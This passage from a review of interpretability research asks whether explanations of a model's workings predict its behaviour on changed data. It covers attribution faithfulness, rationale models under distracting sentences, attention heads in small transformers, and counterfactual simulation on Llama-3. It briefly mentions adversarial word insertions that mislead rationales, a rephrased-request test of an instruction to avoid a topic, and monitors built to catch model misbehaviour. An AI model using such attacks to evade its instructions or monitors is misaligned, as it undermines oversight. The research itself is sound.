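The attention-based method's score rose by 0.13 from Yelp to SST, but the score for random words rose by 0.18. Integrated gradients did no better than random words on SST, even though its score had also risen. The classifier's F1 fell from 96.9 to 86.8, so the higher explanation scores did not indicate better performance. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend judging an explanation by how much it outscores random words. By that standard, the attention-based method became less faithful on SST and more faithful on IMDb.

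The highlighted words can also change with the training domain. For the product review "Work great and sound good", models trained on reviews of music or instruments emphasised "sound good", while one trained on grocery reviews emphasised "Work great".

### Classifiers that see only the selected words

Some classifiers base their answer directly on the explanation. One part of the model reads the whole text and selects words, and another part gives the answer after seeing only those words. The rest of the text can therefore affect the answer only by influencing which words are selected.

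Chrysostomou and Aletras tested two such designs. One learns to select words and classify the text together. Its F1 was not significantly different from that of a similar model given the full text in 9 of 12 tests on new domains. Each model had only five runs, so this is weak evidence that the two are equally good. The other design takes the words with the highest attribution scores from one BERT model and trains a second BERT model on them. With attention-based scores, a version trained on SST had an F1 of 88.1 on Yelp, against 87.9 for the full-text model. A version trained on Yelp scored 94.0 on Yelp reviews but only 59.3 on SST, where the full-text model scored 86.8. Someone reviewing that version on Yelp data would have known exactly which words the classifier was given, but this would not have warned them that it would fail on SST.

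Faithfulness scores were not a reliable warning either. For each pair of datasets, Chrysostomou and Aletras checked whether attribution methods with higher faithfulness scores produced more accurate classifiers of this second kind. The rank correlations ranged from −0.67 to 0.97, and few were statistically significant.

Selecting words should help most when the new text contains irrelevant material that the model can leave out. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this by adding a distracting sentence to each input. For example, a positive review of a beer's appearance might end with "The tea looks horrible." The right answer is still "positive", and a good selector would skip the added sentence.

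Across five tasks, the most carefully written distracting sentences lowered the performance of ordinary full-text models by 11% to 27%. Models that select words before making a prediction often lost less than 10%, though the result depended heavily on the distracting sentence's position and wording. They did best when they did not select that sentence.

Models whose selector was trained on human rationales lost 4 to 10 points more under attack than models that learned to select words without human help. This may be because people had marked only clean texts, so the rationales contained no examples of distracting text to ignore. Chen and colleagues improved robustness by up to 4.9 points by adding artificial rationales to the training. They suggest evaluating such models with distracting text as well as on agreement with human rationales.

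Adding words to a text can also change a model's explanation without changing its prediction. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) searched for such words and found that they could make models select spurious evidence. Training that protected the models' predictions against attack did little to protect their rationales.

### Explanations that models write themselves

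Large language models usually explain their answers in sentences instead of highlighting words. Ross, Peters and Marasović studied an early form of this in 2022. They trained models to write a human-style explanation after each answer, then tested whether this made the models rely less on shortcuts, using HANS and other cases where common shortcuts give the wrong answer.

The explanations tended to help when there was little training data and to hurt when there was more. On the larger sentence-pair datasets, most models trained with explanations did worse on the difficult cases than models trained on answers alone. Larger models benefited more from explanations than smaller ones of the same type. But the largest had 774 million parameters, tiny by 2026 standards, so the results are a poor guide to how current models would respond to the same training.

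*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) argues that training encourages larger models to give convincing explanations more than faithful ones. The paper does not test whether plausible explanations go with higher accuracy on changed data, but it includes an example of how they can hide a shortcut. Someone asked a model whether "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible, with "implausible" as option A and "plausible" as option B. The model chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football. With the options swapped, it chose B again, now meaning "implausible", and explained that midfielders like Silva don't usually take throws. Neither explanation mentioned the order of the options, and a reviewer who saw only the first would have had little reason to suspect that it mattered.

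## Do explanations of a model's internal workings predict better?

An attribution map cannot distinguish the lesion model from the scanner-texture model, but their internal calculations must differ, because they give different answers at hospital B. Some researchers therefore look inside the network for signs of the learned rule instead of scoring parts of the input.

### Heads, ablation and intervention

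Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words, parts of words or single symbols) and updates a list of numbers for each token, layer by layer. Its attention heads move information between tokens. For token $i$, a head computes a "query" $q_i$, and for each token $j$ up to that point a "key" $k_j$. Leaving out a scaling constant, the weight it gives to token $j$ is

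$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l)} .$$

The weights add up to 1, and the head passes on a mix of information from the earlier tokens in those proportions. Researchers can record the weights to see which tokens each head draws on, but the weights don't show what the rest of the network does with that information.

Ablation tests whether a component matters by disabling it, for instance by making an attention head weight all earlier tokens equally, and measuring how the answers change. A causal intervention tests a more specific claim, such as what a component represents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered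 "Austin". When the researchers replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the feature had not represented the state, the swap should have failed.

### Counting or nesting

Interventions of this kind test what happens when someone changes the network, but a reviewer needs to know what happens when the data change. Li and colleagues tested that directly in 2025. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses, using data that fitted two rules equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones. Every valid training string satisfied both rules and every invalid one broke both, so all the models could reach at least 99% accuracy with either rule.

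The rules disagree on a string such as)((), which has three parentheses of each kind.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Opened minus closed so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The total at the end is zero, so the counting rule accepts the string. The total is below zero at position 3, because the closing parenthesis there has no matching opening parenthesis before it, so the nesting rule rejects the string. Li and colleagues tested every model on 1,000 strings like this one. Some models accepted all of them, some rejected nearly all, and others fell in between. This is a small example of the underspecification problem, since accuracy on familiar strings could not show how each model would treat these.

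Li and colleagues then looked at the attention weights on familiar strings only. In some models, an attention head gave positions where the running total was below zero consistently more weight than all the others, or consistently less. They counted a head as tracking nesting if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the new strings, as the nesting rule requires. The lack of such a head was a less useful sign, because about a third of the models that rejected most of the new strings didn't have one.

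In a stricter test, Li and colleagues made forecasts for models they had set aside. They compared forecasts based on the heads with forecasts based on 15 general measures of attention, such as the largest attention weight, and with forecasts based only on the training settings (depth, number of heads and weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small). The table gives the AUC for identifying models that follow the nesting rule.

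| Forecast based on | New models, familiar settings | New models, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention figures | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When other models with the same settings were available for comparison, the settings alone gave the best forecast. For a combination of depth and weight decay that the forecaster had not seen, the settings were almost useless, but the attention patterns still provided some information. Reviewers usually don't have hundreds of similar models to compare, so the second column is more relevant.

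This is closer to a fair test than most of the image and text studies. But Li and colleagues knew both candidate rules in advance, and looked for heads that track nesting because nesting was one of them. The general attention figures did not depend on that knowledge, but turning them into a forecast required 150 other models whose behaviour on the new strings was already known. A hospital that had never thought of scanner texture would not know to look for a rule based on it, or how other models behave when it changes.

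In the same experiment, 18 of the 90 one-layer models followed a rule that nobody had planned. They judged the new strings by their first symbol alone, accepting those that began with an opening parenthesis. They cannot have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it accepts about half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar data. If so, even a complete and accurate account of how such a model handles familiar strings could leave out the rule it uses on new ones.

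### Forming questions

Li and colleagues repeated the test on 79 larger transformers, of about 19 million parameters each, that turn English statements into questions. For example, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. These were always the same word in the training data, but they differ in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first one gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

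In 59 of the models, an attention head in the first three layers gave the main auxiliary more than a fifth of its attention weight on at least 80% of familiar sentences. Judging by the reported precision and recall, about 45 of these 59 models (76%) mostly moved the main auxiliary in new sentences, compared with about 8 of the 20 models (40%) without such a head. That is a considerable difference, but a reviewer who relied on the head would still be wrong about roughly one in four of the models that have it. The AUC on held-out models was 0.76.

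### Predictive heads that opposed the rule

The most common type of head predicted nesting, but not because the models used it to check nesting. Li and colleagues distinguished two kinds of head by their behaviour on strings like `)(()`. One kind gives the most weight to position 3, where the violation is, and the other gives more weight to the remaining five positions. Models with either kind tended to follow the nesting rule.

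The team then ablated attention by making every head weight all earlier symbols equally. Models with the first kind of head then followed the nesting rule less often, as expected if the head helped detect violations. Models with the second kind followed it more often, so their attention patterns had been reducing rule-following even though they predicted it. Ablating one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions. In the question-forming models, ablating the predictive heads changed almost nothing.

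Li and colleagues conjecture that the second kind of head may be a by-product of learning to nest, or may malfunction on new strings. Either way, it is a sign, like red hair in their comparison from genetics, which can indicate a different response to painkillers without causing it. Such a sign is useful for forecasting but a poor guide to repairs, since a team that strengthened these heads to encourage nesting could have made the problem worse.

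Checking faithfulness on familiar data can also mislead. Flattening all the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often had a large effect on new strings. Across models, the correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. A reviewer who ran the ablation on familiar strings before deployment could have concluded that attention hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suggest that the models have backup mechanisms that make up for the loss on familiar strings but fail on new ones. A quarter of the heads that matched the second pattern on familiar strings switched to highlighting violations on new ones.

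### Looking for a known mechanism in a new input

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, predicted which of a single model's answers would be right. Their best predictions came from the parts of the model that cause its answers. Their question differs from that of Li and colleagues, who compared many models and forecast which rule each would follow.

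The approach starts with a simple account of how the model solves a task. In one task, the model reads that Anna and Ben were working at a shop and that Ben decided to give a book to someone, and it has to name the person mentioned only once. According to this account, the model works out whether that name came first or second, then copies the name from that position. Here the name came first, so the answer is "Anna".

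To find where the model stores the position, the researchers run it on two prompts and transplant part of its internal state from one to the other. If $r_{\text{base}}$ and $r_{\text{source}}$ are the internal states for the two prompts, and the rows of $Q$ are the directions thought to hold the position, the new state is

$$r_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^\top Q)\,r_{\text{base}} + Q^\top Q\,r_{\text{source}} .$$

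Suppose the base prompt mentions Carl, Dana, and then Carl again, so the right answer is "Dana", the second name. Inserting "first" from the Anna prompt should change the answer to "Carl". A training procedure adjusts $Q$ so that as many transplants as possible have the predicted effect.

The researchers then use what they have found in two ways:

- Counterfactual simulation takes the stored position from a new prompt and inserts it into several ordinary prompts that the model answered correctly. If the model gave the first name on the new prompt, it should now give the first name on these too. The score is the share of transplants that work, so nine out of ten gives 0.9. A low score suggests that the answer did not come from the usual mechanism.
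- Value probing trains a simple classifier to read the position from the internal state on ordinary prompts. The score is the classifier's confidence on the new prompt, because an unclear reading may mean that the mechanism has broken down.

They tested both on five tasks with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model from 2024, with two changes to the prompts for each task. The usual alternative is to trust answers that the model gives a high probability. The table compares counterfactual simulation with the best of four such confidence scores, for one of the two changes per task. Each figure is an AUC, which measures how well a method tells right answers from wrong ones.

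| Task | Change to the prompts | Confidence, ordinary | Simulation, ordinary | Confidence, changed | Simulation, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a price is within a range | Different currency symbol | 0.804 | 0.907 | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Give the name mentioned once | Chinese names | 0.935 | 0.999 | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| Name a city's country | Worked examples all from Suriname | 0.836 | 0.908 | 0.739 | 0.931 |
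| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Extra option claiming that A is correct | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Obey an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter | Rephrased request | 0.682 | 0.919 | 0.739 | 0.772 |

Simulation ranked first in eight of the ten comparisons on changed prompts. Its advantage grew as the task got harder for the model. When the examples in the city task came from Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate, and confidence and simulation both had an AUC of about 0.93. When the examples came from Suriname, the model was 72% accurate. Simulation's AUC stayed at about 0.93, but confidence's dropped to 0.739.

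Value probing was less dependable. It predicted better than confidence after the currency changed, with an AUC of 0.777, but its AUC was only 0.611 with Chinese names. Reading the internal state without knowing which part matters could be even worse. On the names task, a classifier trained to predict correct answers from the state at the last word of the prompt had an AUC of 0.822 on ordinary prompts and 0.444 on rephrased ones, which is slightly worse than guessing.

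Some early-layer states strongly affected the answer but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly. A faithful explanation of an early step can therefore be of little use for predicting whether the answer will be right.

The gains depend on how much the researchers already know. Nobody fully understands how the model answers exam questions on subjects from algebra to international law, so the team could use only the mechanism for picking an option. Simulation then had little or no advantage. It also helps to know how to recognise an answer in the model's output. A version that compared only the first words of the output had an AUC of 0.624 after the change of currency and 0.655 after the rephrased request, both lower than the AUCs for confidence.

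Critics had warned that this way of locating a mechanism can create an illusion of having found one. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the critics' definition of an illusion would also reject good explanations, and that the illusions seen in practice came from how the critics trained and evaluated the method. Several of those who wrote the reply also worked on the 2025 study. That study's success on changed prompts is some evidence for their view, since an illusory mechanism would be unlikely to predict errors so well.

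Both methods have to run the model on the new input, so they can warn a user about a single answer but can't replace a review before deployment. They don't need the correct answer for that input, which would help a hospital with unlabelled images, but they assume that the mechanism found on familiar data is the right one. They would therefore miss the marker model's errors, because that model uses the marker in the same way at both hospitals.

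### Simplified accounts that stop matching the model

Nobody can follow every number in a network, so an account of its workings is always a simplification. Researchers usually defend a simplification by showing that it reproduces the model's behaviour on the data they have. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the simplification still matches the model when the data change.

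In one study, researchers trained two-layer transformers to predict the closing bracket in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The models learned something close to an algorithm a person might write, in which the first layer computes each bracket's depth and the second finds the most recent open bracket at the current depth. The researchers then simplified the second layer by keeping only the few directions along which its queries and keys varied most over 1,000 training strings.

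The simplified model, which kept only four directions, made nearly the same predictions as the original on arrangements of brackets like those in training. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. Anyone using the simplified model to predict the original's behaviour would have expected failures that did not happen.

Suppose, for example, that each key has two coordinates, and the first accounts for 99% of the variation in the training strings. If the right bracket always has the highest first coordinate in those strings, dropping the second coordinate changes nothing. But if two brackets in a new string tie on the first coordinate, the original model can still use the second to pick the right one, while the simplified model cannot. Friedman and colleagues found something similar in their models, where the simplified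 keys seemed to encode little more than whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which is often enough for familiar strings.

Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. It made the second layer put all its weight on the single highest-scoring bracket instead of spreading it. The simplified model matched the original well on familiar strings and on new arrangements. But it did slightly better than the original on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where the original was about 75% accurate. A forecast based on it would have been too optimistic for those strings.

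The same problem appeared in models trained on Java to predict the next character of code, then tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplified versions agreed with the originals less often in the unfamiliar languages. The gap was largest when a model had to repeat a name used earlier in the program. Simplifying one head reduced agreement to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in another language. Agreement was not clearly lower for more deeply nested Java.

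These results do not contradict those of Li and colleagues, where attention heads only had to correlate with a rule across many models. Friedman and colleagues tested whether a simplified account could stand in for one particular model, which is much closer to what a reviewer does. They compare the problem to one in neuroscience, where researchers long studied the eye's nerve cells with simple bars and grids. Those patterns could not have revealed that some of the cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background.

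### Treating an interpretation as a forecast

Lee and colleagues would count an interpretation as an evaluation only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They judge that none of four common families of method meets all three standards. One of these, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a network's internal state into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In one case, researchers studying chat conversations found a feature linked to refusing harmful requests, but it did not carry over when the model read ordinary web text. Lee and colleagues also list more general faults. Changing one feature often alters several behaviours, the same change can work on some inputs but not others, and several features may seem to control the same behaviour.

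They rate attention patterns worst, judging that these fail all three of their tests, including prediction. In the parentheses experiment, however, attention patterns did predict behavior, at least for small models. This may be because Li and colleagues turned the pattern into a rule with a numerical threshold, applied it to every model and counted the errors, rather than relying on an interpretation of a few attention patterns.

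Developers of the largest models have become less ambitious about explaining them completely. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding how networks work. The team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less by reading it. Another is that investigators want to know what led models to misbehave in real incidents. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

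In much of this work, researchers inspect a model while it acts or afterwards, as Huang and colleagues do, rather than predicting its behaviour from familiar data. But Lindsey also wants to anticipate how training will shape a model. Methods that translate internal activity into text have made progress and support some of Anthropic's monitors, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

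Šekrst and Geld examine a method that trains one network to describe an internal state in English and another to rebuild the state from the description. They explain that a good reconstruction shows the text contains enough information to identify the state, but not that the text is true. A nickname can likewise identify a person without describing them. The method's developers checked their main findings in other ways, for instance by editing a description and seeing whether the model's behaviour changed to match. Without such checks, a fluent description can be as misleading as a plausible heatmap, and may be more persuasive.

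### From small models to large ones

Li and colleagues' forecasts worked on models with at most 19 million parameters, but a large language model can have many thousands of times as many. The same approach would work on large models only if they fell into recognisable groups on new data, as the small ones mostly did, and researchers knew what those groups were. Even the parentheses task, which had two obvious rules, turned out to have a third. A model that reads radiographs or writes reports could follow many partial rules at once.

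Researchers would also have to be able to keep reading the sign of each rule inside the model. Li and colleagues warn that a single head tends to matter less in a larger network, so the pattern that reveals a rule may be spread over many components. Researchers would then need a simplified account of the model to find the pattern, and would have to show that the account still matches the model on data unlike the data they used to build it. The work also takes a lot of computing power, and Huang and colleagues did not have enough to run counterfactual simulation on a 70-billion-parameter model.

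Finding a correlation between a sign and a behaviour also requires many models. Li and colleagues could train 270 and observe how each behaved. Developers train few of their largest models, so they would have to rely on correlations found in smaller ones. The fall in AUC from 0.85 to 0.73 when the depth or weight decay was unfamiliar suggests that these correlations would predict less accurately in the larger models, and the difference between a three-layer network and a commercial one is far greater.

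A competition that opened in 2026 tests forecasts of this kind on much larger models. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, give entrants a mathematical olympiad problem that a model has solved and a type of change, such as different side lengths for a triangle. Entrants must use the model's internal workings to predict whether it will still be right on most of the altered versions. This is closer to a review before deployment than Huang and colleagues' task, because entrants forecast behaviour on a kind of change instead of checking an answer the model has already given.

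In the organisers' own trials on an 8-billion-parameter model, a classifier that read the model's internal state at the last word of the problem was right up to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used signs of confidence during the model's reasoning reached 69%. The margins of error were about 8 and 10 points respectively, so the first result may be no better than chance. These were simple starting methods that entrants may well improve on, but the more accurate one so far used signs of confidence and did not identify any mechanism.

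The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, hopes to predict failures without relying on sampled cases. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes a plan to record the structure a model acquires during training and combine it with a description of the inputs the model will receive. Researchers would use both to calculate how often the model will fail, even if no one has seen it fail. That would help the buyer of the horse classifier, but it is still a research plan, and the description of the new inputs would have to be accurate enough to include the copyright tags.
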